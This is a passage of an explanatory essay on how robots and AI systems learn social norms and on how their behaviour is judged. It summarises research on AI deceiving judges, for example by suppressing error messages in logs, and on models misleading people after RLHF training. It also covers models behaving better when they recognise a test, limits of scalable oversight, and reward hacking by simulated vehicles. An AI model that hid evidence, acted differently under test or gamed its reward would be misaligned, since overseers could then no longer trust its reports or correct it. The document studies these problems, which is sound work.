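People sometimes walk in ways that few would defend. Suppose commuters leave most strangers a meter of room but swerve two meters around anyone who looks poor. A robot that learned this pattern would predict the commuters' paths very accurately, but if it moved the same way, it would insult people who look poor. Hurtado, Londoño and Valada (2021), in *From Learning to Relearning*, warn that robots that imitate human movement can reproduce and amplify discrimination in this way.

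Their main technical example is a system that estimates how much private space each person wants from the person's gender, distance and relationship to the robot. Its rules never allow the closer of two zones for women. The system keeps learning from people's reactions, but it updates only its estimate of the relationship, so the robot would never use the closer zone for a woman, however she responded. Women could therefore get worse service from a robot that brings medicine or gives directions. This bias came from a rule that people wrote, so it is only indirect evidence about what robots pick up from watching crowds. It does show that further learning may not remove a bias if the designers put it in a part of the system that learning can't change.

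Hurtado and colleagues propose a second stage of learning, in which the robot checks its decisions for systematic differences between groups and updates its behavior when it finds an unfair one. They consider it acceptable for a robot to move more slowly near older people than near younger ones, because the groups differ physically, but unacceptable for its speed to depend on race. Most people would agree with this distinction, but both cases would appear in the data as a difference between groups. The robot can't learn the distinction from the paths it observes, so somebody has to supply it.

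### Whether robots belong on the sidewalk

Two neighbors can agree on exactly how a delivery robot should pass them and still disagree about whether it should be on the sidewalk. The way people walk reveals little about whether they want the robot there, since they have to step around it either way, so researchers and officials have had to ask them.

Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, surveyed 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan about self-driving cleaning robots in their city. On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely), acceptance averaged 5.74 in Germany and 5.44 in Japan. The difference barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.045) and was one of 21 comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance. Both groups were clearly accepting, but apparently for different reasons. In a statistical model of the answers, acceptance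 depended directly on usefulness, interest and anger among the Germans, and on trust, surprise and fear among the Japanese. Participants saw only one still picture and a short description, so the survey measures attitudes to the idea of such a robot.

British opinion looks more hostile in a YouGov survey reported in Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026), in which 60% of people in the UK said that delivery robots should not be on pavements. The figure comes from Living Streets, a group campaigning for a ban, which gave neither the sample size nor the dates. YouGov's *Signed, sealed, delivered* describes an early 2025 survey of more than 1,700 British online shoppers, of whom only 37% felt negative about robots delivering packages. The questions differ too much to show a change of opinion, but the results suggest that the answer may depend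 on whether people are thinking as customers waiting for a package or as pedestrians sharing the pavement, and many people are both.

The most lopsided result comes from Chicago, where two companies, Coco and Serve, run about 100 delivery robots. Daniel La Spata, alderman for the city's 1st Ward, asked residents whether they agreed that the companies should be allowed to expand there. *Delivery Robots in the 1st Ward* (La Spata, 2026) reports that 83.7% of respondents strongly disagreed. Block Club Chicago's *Why Many Chicagoans Are Saying No To More Delivery Robots* reports almost 500 replies, roughly 1% of the people in a typical Chicago ward. According to Futurism's *You've Been Served*, La Spata's office circulated the survey online after a community meeting about the robots. People with strong feelings were probably the most likely to reply, so the percentage is a poor estimate of what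 the whole ward thinks.

Opinions may also change with experience, though it is unclear in which direction. Miki Kuusi, chief executive of the delivery company Deliveroo, told Business Matters that people imagine all kinds of problems and then find that the robots blend in. WBEZ Chicago's *What to know about Chicago's delivery robots and the debate over them* (2026) describes how Ainsley Harris, a resident, at first found the robots "kind of cute" but liked them less as more appeared on the narrow sidewalks where she walks with a stroller, a dog and a child on a bike. A city that surveys people before and after such a change still has to decide which answer should count, and a developer faces a similar decision with the patient who has come to prefer flattery.

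### When people disagree about an AI's answers

AI assistants also face both kinds of case. How to open a formal letter is largely a convention, and a system can learn it from the letters people write. Patients, families and traditions differ on whether a seriously ill patient should be told the diagnosis before the family, and the choice may leave the patient or the family worse off.

Some apparent disagreement is only noise. People who answered questions about the crowded Austin scenes often disagreed, although most of the questions were about what was happening rather than what anyone should do. But people also differ in what they want from AI. For the 2025 paper *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied more than the answers of 21 leading language models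 did. This is a problem for learning as well as fairness. Developers usually learn preferences by asking people to choose between several answers from a model. If all the answers reflect a similar outlook, someone with a different outlook cannot show it, just as the porter could not reveal her motive when she had only two paths to choose from.

### Averages, separate answers and roles

One response is to combine everyone's preferences into a single score. Suppose that 60 of a hospital's 100 patients want to hear a diagnosis before their families do and 40 want their families to hear first. They rate the two policies out of 10:

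| | Tell the patient first | Tell the family first |
|---|---|---|
| 60 patients | 9 | 5 |
| 40 patients | 1 | 8 |
| Average of all 100 | 5.8 | 6.2 |

Telling the patient first wins a vote by 60 to 40. Telling the family first gets the better average rating, because the minority objects to telling the patient first much more strongly than the majority objects to telling the family first. More data about the patients' preferences would not settle which method to use, because that depends on how much a strong objection should count. Averaging also works only if one person's 9 means the same as another's. A developer who trains a single reward function on everybody's choices has taken a position on both questions, perhaps without noticing.

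Another response is to represent several value systems instead of forcing them into one. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues' 2024 *Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* describes three ways to do this. A model can present the range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular outlook when someone asks it to, or give different answers in the proportions in which a population holds them. For the diagnosis, the second is better than a vote or an average, because the hospital's system can ask each patient in advance and all 100 can have what they want.

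This depends on people being able to have separate answers. The porter and the nurse can't each have a personal rule about which side to keep to, because a convention helps only if they share it. A city also can't provide one sidewalk with robots for the residents who like them and another without robots for everyone else. The same problem arises when an AI system's work affects people other than its user. If an assistant completely adopts the user's outlook when it writes a complaint about a neighbor, the neighbor has no say.

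A third group of researchers wants to move away from preferences as the target. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that an AI system should follow normative standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that stakeholders should negotiate and agree on those standards. A nurse already works this way. When a patient's son asks to see the medical file, the rules of her profession, her employer and the law determine most of what she may tell him. She follows those rules rather than calculating what would please the most people, and even people who would have preferred different rules can rely on her to do so.

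Hadfield reaches a similar position from the study of human societies. Hadfield argues that societies get people to behave well toward one another by classifying conduct as acceptable or unacceptable, rather than by giving everyone the same or average preferences. They do this through informal pressure and formal institutions such as courts, and people adjust their behavior to the classification. On this view, adding up preferences misses this process, even when it includes a wide range of people. Hadfield proposes building systems that can work out a community's norms, training models to justify their behavior in ways that hold up in debate, and having juries of people oversee what models do.

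Recordings of the doorway can't establish whether the cleaner ought to wait, but a hospital can adopt a rule that anyone responding to an emergency goes first and that rank otherwise doesn't matter. A robot could then follow the rule even where most of the staff don't. Lawmakers have already made choices of this kind for sidewalks. Pennsylvania law, for example, classes delivery robots as pedestrians, a status that couldn't be learned from watching pedestrians.

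Roles give less guidance when nobody has settled what they require. A general-purpose assistant may act as tutor, clerk and confidant within an hour, and the standards for those roles conflict. A tutor should hold back an answer that a clerk should supply. The elevator studies showed a milder version of this problem, since no established role determined who should go first. Institutions can also have unjust rules, which a system that defers to them will carry out as reliably as the fair ones.

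La Spata's decision shows the strength and weakness of the institutional approach. He announced that neither company would expand further in the ward, though Coco could keep its small existing area. His survey was a weak measure of opinion, but the decision had some legitimacy that didn't depend on the accuracy of the 83.7%, because he had held a public meeting, his office had a say in the matter, and residents who disagree can vote against him. However, one official made the final decision based on a few hundred replies, and it did not bind neighboring wards.

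The British government plans to let local leaders decide whether to host new trials. A transport minister told Parliament in July 2026 that no permanent regulations would take effect without detailed public consultation. By October, the robots were already running in seven towns and cities, according to Living Streets.

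## Judging whether the behavior was good

Someone has to check how well a robot follows its rules, whoever makes them. A camera above a hospital corridor can record every collision, how long each person took to walk through, and how close a robotic wheelchair came to them, but not whether a nurse felt crowded or thought the wheelchair rude. Researchers have to ask her or guess from the measurements.

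### Eight principles and no agreed measure

The eight principles of Francis and colleagues vary widely in how much of each a camera could capture:

| Principle | What the robot should do | What a camera could count |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Harm nobody and damage nothing | Collisions and near misses |
| Comfort | Cause no annoyance or stress | Nothing directly |
| Legibility | Move so that others can tell what it is trying to do | How early people settle on a side |
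| Politeness | Be considerate, for example by not cutting people off | How often it cuts someone off |
| Social competency | Follow local norms | Passes on the customary side |
| Understanding others | Predict and accommodate what people are doing | Conflicts, but not their cause |
| Proactivity | Take the initiative to prevent or end a standoff | Time lost in standoffs |
| Contextual appropriateness | Balance the other seven to suit the situation | Nothing directly |

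The eighth principle causes much of the difficulty in judging behavior. Francis and colleagues treat the first seven as goals that the robot pursues while still reaching its destination, and the eighth as what determines how much each goal matters. For a robot rushing an emergency drug to a doctor, politeness matters less than arriving. The same recording can therefore deserve a good score for one job and a bad score for another.

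Roboticists have not agreed on a standard set of measures. In *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers choose whichever measures they consider relevant, often overlook the trade-offs between them, and frequently have no evidence that a measure matches what people think of the robot.

### How well counting predicts ratings

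Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues collected 4,427 robot trajectories, 182 of them real and the rest simulated. They showed people overhead videos of the trajectories with a description of the robot's job, and asked for a rating on a slider from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". The table shows how closely some common measures correlated with the ratings on trajectories held back for testing (0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 a perfect one):

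| Measure | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| Most people within 0.4 meters at once | −0.42 |
| Collisions with people | −0.39 |
| Reaching the goal | 0.37 |
| Shortest time to collision | 0.12 |
| Smallest distance to a person | 0.01 |
| Learned measure | 0.80 |

A correlation of 0.42 accounts for about 17% of the variation in ratings, and one of 0.80 for about 64%. Distance correlates surprisingly weakly with the ratings. Its correlation rises to 0.40 if only the rank order counts, probably because half a meter matters a lot when the robot is close and hardly at all when it is across the room.

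The learned measure is a neural network. Its inputs include the robot's movements, counts like those in the table, and a language model's numerical descriptions of the job, such as its urgency. The network gave the slowest runs scores close to zero when the job was to find a fire extinguisher, but the fastest runs lost the most points when the robot was carrying samples of a deadly virus.

The comparison favors the network because it could combine many counts and had learned from the same raters, while each count was used alone. The ratings were also more consistent than public opinion. Of 49 participants, the researchers removed 15 who had not answered all the control questions, then 12 who had contradicted themselves or differed too much from the average. The remaining 22 agreed with one another partly because the researchers had selected them for agreement. The 0.80 therefore shows that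 a machine can learn a majority's taste, but it is little evidence about anyone outside that majority.

Watching a video is also different from standing in the corridor. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, had 32 volunteers walk toward a robot in a hallway and rate their comfort from 1 to 5. The robot moved at 1.4 or 2.8 meters per second, about normal walking pace or twice that. Comfort was most closely related to the projected time to collision (how soon the two would collide if neither changed course), but even this relationship was moderate.

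The group then combined six measures into a rule for predicting whether someone would feel comfortable, which they defined as a rating of 4 or 5. The rule was right in 96 of 145 encounters, or 66.2%, compared with 56.6% for a rule based on distance alone. But people felt comfortable in 95 of the 145 encounters, so always predicting comfort would have been right 65.5% of the time. The rule still had some predictive value, since people were comfortable in 78% of the encounters where it predicted comfort and in 49% of the others. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the rule on the same data they used to build it, so it would probably do worse with new people.

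Adding more measures doesn't necessarily help. Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics vs Surveys*, asked 70 people to rate animations of 24 real runs. A computer sorted the runs into two groups, once using 11 measures and once using the ratings. The two sortings agreed no better than chance, scoring −0.04 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best of the 2,047 possible combinations of measures scored 0.54, but with so many combinations and only 24 runs, a few were likely to score well by luck.

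In *RESONATE*, Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from people who had shared the room with the robot. They ran each of eight controllers five times in each of eight kinds of encounter, with 30 participants. In a narrow turn, the controller that kept furthest from people, at an average of 0.83 meters, stopped at the corner and failed in four of its five runs. Participants gave it the lowest possible score for natural movement. Their favorite in that encounter kept only 0.50 meters away and reached its goal in three of five runs. Other encounters produced different rankings. Five runs are too few to establish most of these differences. The only statistically significant difference in ratings was the cautious controller's low score for naturalness.

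Ratings are also an imperfect standard. Ratings alone would not have shown that signaling helped the distracted walkers in Goyal and colleagues' hallway study.

### The same people in a hurry

Which robot causes the least delay can depend on who is walking, even though delay seems easy to measure. *PopNavShift* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared three controllers in simulation. A reactive robot carries on and adjusts when a conflict is imminent. An early-yielding robot looks further ahead, pulls aside and waits. A reciprocal robot expects both parties to adjust.

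The group created varied pedestrians from 600 synthetic personas, which are written records of invented people's patience, caution, mobility and other traits. The language model Gemini 3.7 Flash chose how each persona would react to a robot in eight situations, for example by slowing down, passing or taking a detour. A fixed formula then converted each persona's choices into seven settings for a simulated walker, including speed, preferred clearance and readiness to yield.

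The walkers met the robot on sidewalks, at crossings, in bottlenecks and elsewhere. There were 312 episodes, and the group ran each one with eight populations and three controllers, making 7,488 robot runs. They also ran every episode without a robot, so that they could subtract the time each person would have taken anyway. The averages over all the robot runs were as follows:

| Outcome | Reactive | Early yielding | Reciprocal |
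|---|---|---|---|
| Robot reached its goal | 90.3% | 81.5% | 87.8% |
| Robot hit a pedestrian | 2.6% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| Robot hit its surroundings | 0.1% | 0.0% | 7.1% |
| Robot's travel time | 22.9 s | 28.4 s | 24.2 s |
| Average pedestrian delay | 1.25 s | 1.06 s | 0.65 s |
| Delay of the worst-affected tenth | 5.13 s | 4.42 s | 2.80 s |

The reactive robot was the quickest and most reliable. The reciprocal robot delayed people least but ran into its surroundings most. The early-yielding robot gave pedestrians the most priority but also hit them most often.

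For the main test, the researchers took the 202 personas whose records showed little or moderate time pressure, gave each a deadline and changed nothing else. When the language model answered the questions again, at least one reaction changed for 201 of the 202. The researchers then compared each pair of controllers in each physical setting to see whether the deadline reversed their ranking. The ranking reversed in 8.6% of comparisons by the robot's travel time, 22.4% by average pedestrian delay and 23.9% by the delay of the worst-affected tenth of pedestrians. On average, the deadline reduced the time people lost to the reactive and reciprocal robots but increased the time they lost to the early-yielding one. A developer who tested only on people with time to spare could therefore choose the wrong robot for a busy station, even if every delay was measured accurately.

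The contrast may partly reflect the size of the gaps between the controllers' averages. Their average travel times differ by 1.3 to 5.5 seconds, but their average delays differ by only 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, so a small change in behavior can more easily reverse the order of the delays. Tan and colleagues also counted two delays as tied only if they were within 0.02 seconds of each other, so some reversals may involve differences too small for a walker to notice.

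Rankings by average delay were still less stable than rankings by travel time when the group changed other parts of the method. With a different language model, the deadline reversed 25.6% of rankings by average delay and 9.1% of rankings by travel time. In a smaller set of scenes, the figures were 10.5% and 3.2% with the original model of pedestrian movement, and 35.2% and 2.4% with a second model. The overall pattern therefore looks more reliable than any particular percentage.

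The pedestrians were invented, and a language model answered for them. Nobody has checked whether real people with those traits would walk that way. Tan and colleagues state that the result is not an estimate of how deadlines affect actual pedestrians. The result shows that rankings can depend on the crowd, but not how often they would on a real sidewalk.

A simulation can measure how much a robot delays someone by repeating the same walk with the robot removed. Nobody can repeat a nurse's walk through a real hospital under the same conditions, so anyone judging a robot there has to infer even how much it delayed her.

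### When the judge sees only part of the result

A hospital could estimate how much a robot delays people by timing them on days without it, since nothing in the robot's design hides the delay. Judging behavior is harder when training rewards a system for how its work looks to someone who can't see all of it.

Leon Lang and colleagues analyzed this in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). In their model, a judge sees some evidence *o* of what a system did and forms a belief about the rest. If *G* is the true value of everything that happened, her score for the system is E[*G* | *o*], the value she expects given what she saw. Training then increases the average of her score, but people wanted it to increase the average of *G*.

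Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to move patient records to a new database, and the move works 80% of the time. Success is worth 10. A failure that staff notice is worth 0, because they can repair it, and a hidden failure is worth −5. The judge sees only a log. A plain log contains error messages if the move fails and is otherwise empty. The agent could also suppress the error messages, or write a detailed log that confirms the result for every record, which subtracts 1 from the value. When the log is empty, the judge thinks there is a 90% chance that the move worked and a 10% chance of a hidden failure, so she scores it at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5.

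| What the agent does | True average value | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a plain log | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Suppresses error messages | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| Writes a detailed log | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The plain log is the best choice but gets the lowest score. Training would favor suppressing the errors, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. If the agent couldn't suppress them, training would favor the detailed log, whose drawbacks outweigh its benefits and which serves mainly to make a good impression. They call this overjustification. They proved that if the highest-scoring behavior is not the best, it must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both.

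Making the judge more suspicious would not fix this. If she lowered her 90% to 80%, suppressing errors would score 7.0 and the plain log would score only 5.6, because she would also trust an honest empty log less. A developer who knows exactly what she saw and how she forms her beliefs can sometimes infer the true values from her scores. In other cases, several sets of values fit her scores equally well, just as several motives fit the porter's path through the corridor.

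A judge can have the same problem when she has everything in front of her but lacks the time or skill to check it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues used human approval to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to check each answer. Without being told to mislead anyone, the models learned to give answers that were more convincing but no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

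Much stronger models have appeared since, and researchers have looked for ways to help the judge. For *RLHS* (2025), Kaiqu Liang and colleagues had evaluators rate an AI system's advice only after seeing a simulation of what would happen next, such as whether a recommended product turned out to have the feature a customer wanted. Models trained on these ratings served users better than models trained on immediate ones. The method lets the judge see the result before rating the advice, much as someone watching a robot pass a person in a corridor sees the result within seconds, but it works only when someone can simulate the outcome realistically or wait for it.

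Another approach uses AI systems to oversee stronger ones. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues used four games to estimate how often a chain of increasingly capable overseers would succeed. For a system 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer, the estimated success rate was 52% in a debate game but 10% in a game about finding backdoors hidden in code. In chess, a player with a 400-point advantage scores about ten points for every one the opponent scores. The success rates come from games, so they may not apply to real oversight.

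Some work can be judged without such a chain. A proof checker can confirm a mathematical proof that its users don't understand, and a test can show whether a program produces the right output.

### Models that recognize a test

Even a judge who sees and understands everything has to assume that a system will behave in use as it did in the test. This assumption is safe in one respect for the Freiburg wheelchair, because none of its eight features distinguishes a laboratory from a hospital ward. In corridor experiments, usually only the people know about the test. A language model may also recognize a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently because of it.

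Suppose a model recognizes 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves 5% of the time when it doesn't recognize a test. If it never mistakes real use for a test, it will misbehave in 5% of real cases but in only 0.5% of tests. Running more tests of the same kind would make the testers more confident in an estimate that is one-tenth of the real rate.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models distinguish tests from real use. They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would give the test the higher rating about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

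Recognizing a test matters only if it affects behavior. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by withholding information it should have disclosed. Covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained model's written reasoning also mentioned more often that it was being tested. When the researchers varied this awareness, they found that it reduced covert actions and its absence increased them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognizing tests. Reading the reasoning can also miss cases of recognition, since a model may recognize a test without writing that it has.

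Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, but the problem remains. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training improved a model or only taught it to game the benchmarks.

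### An outside judgment of Anthropic's models

Anthropic argues in its report that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning aims or behavior that conflict with what people intend. Its reasons are that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from narrower kinds. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic's rating of this risk had risen from "very low" to "low". It also describes a gap in the classifiers for chemical and biological risks that Anthropic failed to notice for eleven months, much longer than it would take people to notice a robot that kept bumping into them.

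In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

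The reviewers too had only a partial view, since they based their review, which they describe as relatively lightweight, entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. The reviewers' agreement that the risk was low is therefore an informed judgment of Anthropic's argument, not an independent test of the models. It also gives little reassurance about later models, because it relies mainly on limits on capability that may not last.

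### Where the difference becomes one of kind

If "observable outcomes" means that people can see what happened, the crowd robot and advanced AI differ only in degree. Anyone can run a program that an AI system wrote and check its output, but nobody can directly see a pedestrian's comfort or how much a robot delayed her. A linen robot that worked alone at night and sent its supervisor a short summary might be harder to judge than a system that writes programs.

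Judging behavior becomes a different kind of problem when a system can influence the evidence about itself. Roboticists misjudge comfort too, but they can reduce their errors by recruiting more people, trying different crowds and asking better questions, because the wheelchair can't edit the video or behave better when it recognizes a researcher. An AI agent that writes its own log or recognizes tests can bias the evidence in one direction, and collecting more of it won't correct the bias. Its developers need evidence that it can't influence, such as records from a separate system or tests it can't tell from ordinary use.

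## What happens when a capable system optimizes what was learned

A reward function can match people's judgments of every path in the recordings and still be wrong about a path nobody has taken. Whether this error causes harm depends largely on how widely the system searches.

### Emptying the corridor

Suppose a robot learned only one of the Freiburg features, closeness to people, and receives a penalty of 1/*d*² for each second it spends *d* meters from someone. For simplicity, its speed is fixed and we count only the second in which it comes closest to anyone. Passing at half a meter gives a penalty of 4, passing at 1 meter gives 1, and keeping to the wall, 1.25 meters away, gives 0.64. But the robot could also weave wildly from wall to wall as it approaches, so that the six people ahead leave by the nearest door while it is still 10 meters away. Its penalty would then be 0.01. If people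 would assign a penalty of 5 to each departure, the six departures would add 30 that the robot doesn't count.

| What the robot does | Learned cost | Cost to people |
|---|---|---|
| Passes at 0.5 meters | 4 | 4 |
| Passes at 1 meter | 1 | 1 |
| Passes at 1.25 meters | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Drives everyone out | 0.01 | 30.01 |

The learned cost is a measurable proxy for what people care about. It is exactly right about the three ordinary paths but ranks the worst option first.

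A local planner starts from a humanlike path and keeps making small changes while each one raises the reward. It moves toward the wall and stops there. A slight weave wouldn't make anyone leave, so it wouldn't raise the reward, and the planner never reaches a wild weave that would. A wider search might generate many complete humanlike paths and keep the one with the highest reward. If one in a million of these paths weaves wildly enough to make people leave, a search of 100 paths has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including one, while a search of 10 million almost certainly will. Both planners use the same reward function, but tests of the local planner would probably not reveal the problem.

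The Freiburg wheelchair had more protection than this. Its objective included everyone's travel time, and it predicted people's movements from recordings in which nobody fled, so it could not predict that weaving would clear the corridor. A capable optimizer, one that can find high-scoring actions unlike anything its teachers showed or foresaw, would probably predict people's reactions better.

### The car that backed up

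In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) gave a simulated car a model of this kind. They used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate what human drivers want, and built the drivers' likely reactions into the car's planning. If *r* is the car's plan and *h*(*r*) is the response to it that suits the human driver best, the car looks for the *r* that maximizes *R*(*r*, *h*(*r*)), where *R* is the car's own reward. Like the cafeteria robot, it replans after every step.

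*Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes a self-driving car that backed up slightly at an intersection so that the human driver would go first. Nobody had programmed reversing as a signal. The car's reward was higher if the person went first, and backing up made it safer for her to go. The planner found the maneuver by predicting how she would respond. In a driving simulator study, the car earned significantly more reward when it planned with such predictions than when it treated people as moving obstacles.

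The planner chose this maneuver for its effect on the driver, whether or not she gained from it. It chose two others the same way, merging in front of a driver to make her slow down and blocking two lanes to push her into a third. The maneuver at the intersection looks courteous because the driver got through first and the car's movement correctly showed her that it would wait, but the researchers supplied the courteous aim and the planner only worked out how to achieve it.

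Later work used the method both to accommodate human drivers and to influence them. In *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018), a selfish car accelerates into a small gap and scares the human driver into braking. A second car, whose reward includes a penalty for inconveniencing her, slows down and merges behind her. The penalty also improved the fit to real human driving, which suggests that people give some weight to courtesy. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) uses similar planning, over five seconds, to persuade a human driver to give up the right of way. The car in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018) falls between these cases. It inches forward at an intersection to find out whether the other driver will let it through. Human drivers do this too, and whether it counts as asking or pushing depends on how far the car goes.

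Sadigh's later essay *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes the goal as safer outcomes. The courtesy term shows that engineers can make the car more considerate once they know which harm to include, but they had to notice the braking first. Dragan also mentions that such planners have trouble escaping poor local optima, which are plans that no small change improves. Engineers want to overcome this limitation, but in the corridor it kept the robot from driving people out.

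### Vehicles that gamed their rewards

Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many actions and repeats those that score well, searches more widely than a local planner. Some simulated vehicles trained this way have found the equivalent of the empty corridor. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track.

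An example closer to the crowd robot is a 2022 study in which Alexander Pan and colleagues trained cars to join a highway from a ramp. They wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop on the ramp, which kept the highway traffic moving fast while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. The researchers tried nine flawed rewards in several environments, and five led to reward hacking. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a work on the law of agency, quotes their observation that more capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one.

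*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines when such behavior counts as reward hacking. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, on which the proxy and the true reward tend to rise and fall together. A system is reward hacking if it optimizes the proxy and ends up with less true reward than the base policy. One of the paper's examples is a driving policy that does worse than ordinary human drivers. By this standard, the corridor robot that forces people out is reward hacking and the one that hugs the wall is not, although both have the same reward function.

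### What a proxy leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when an incomplete reward must eventually do harm. They assume that people value several attributes of the world, that limited resources force trade-offs among these attributes, that the reward includes only some of them, and that the system increases the reward as far as it can.

One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The reward mentions only the first two, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose the site begins with plenty of diversity and well-being, and that no amount can fall below zero:

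| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The reward rises throughout, but the total value rises at first and then falls below where it began. Someone who checked the site midway would conclude that the reward was working.

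In this table, the zero floor limits the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can end up below any given level of well-being if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must eventually be either impossible or undesirable, for example when each attribute brings diminishing returns and takes steadily more resources to increase. Second, something the reward omits must be able to get bad enough. The result holds for every optimization method that pushes the reward to its limit.

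The second condition accounts for much of the crowd robot's safety. Its reward may omit the patients' sleep and the porters' dignity, but a small machine that only drives can't do much harm to either. An AI system that ran the hospital's admissions could do far more harm to whatever its reward omitted.

A reward can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for something useful only as a means can lead to severe misalignment. Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of 100 for each delivery, which takes 1,000 seconds, for an average of 0.1 per second. It also gets 0.2 for each second it spends in a clear corridor, because walkers in the recordings seemed to like clear corridors, though only because the corridors helped them get where they were going. A robot that maximizes its average reward will find an empty corridor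 and stay there. A robot that planned only a few steps ahead would still make the delivery once it was near the end of its route.

### Whether any proxy is safe

Skalse and colleagues asked whether a proxy could be safe no matter how hard a system optimizes it. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some way of behaving, A, above another, B, while the true reward ranks B above A. An unhackable proxy may rank two behaviors as equal when the true reward favors one, but it never reverses their order.

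Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic and the bedroom, it may neglect the kitchen, but the reward is unhackable because increasing it never leaves the house dirtier. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, the reward is hackable, because the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would prefer the reverse. Ignoring differences in importance can also make a reward hackable. A reward of 1 per room is unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable if they are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, because the kitchen is then worth more than the other two rooms together.

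These safe cases exist because the robot has only eight choices of rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can vary its behavior by any degree, for example by choosing each action with any probability, every proxy reward can be hacked unless it ranks all behavior exactly as the true reward does or rates all behavior equally. This holds even when considering only behavior that scores nearly as well as possible.

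The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts every reversal, however small or unlikely. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if the robot could somehow solve climate change while leaving the dishes dirty, but no dishwashing robot is likely to discover how. A hackable proxy may therefore never lead to hacking in practice. The theorem still rules out a guarantee based on the reward alone, so safety has to come from restricting what the system can do or how hard it optimizes, and the corridor restricts both.

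### How much optimization is too much

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of harder optimization on language models at OpenAI. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and optimized GPT-3 models against these proxies. They treated the large model's score as the true measure of how good the answers were.

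One method they used was to generate *n* answers and keep the one the proxy scored highest, much like the wider search in the corridor. The distance this moves a system from its original behavior, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. That is about 3.6 for the best of 100 answers and 15.1 for the best of 10 million. If *K* is this distance and *d* is its square root, the true score followed the formula

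true score = *d*(α − β*d*)

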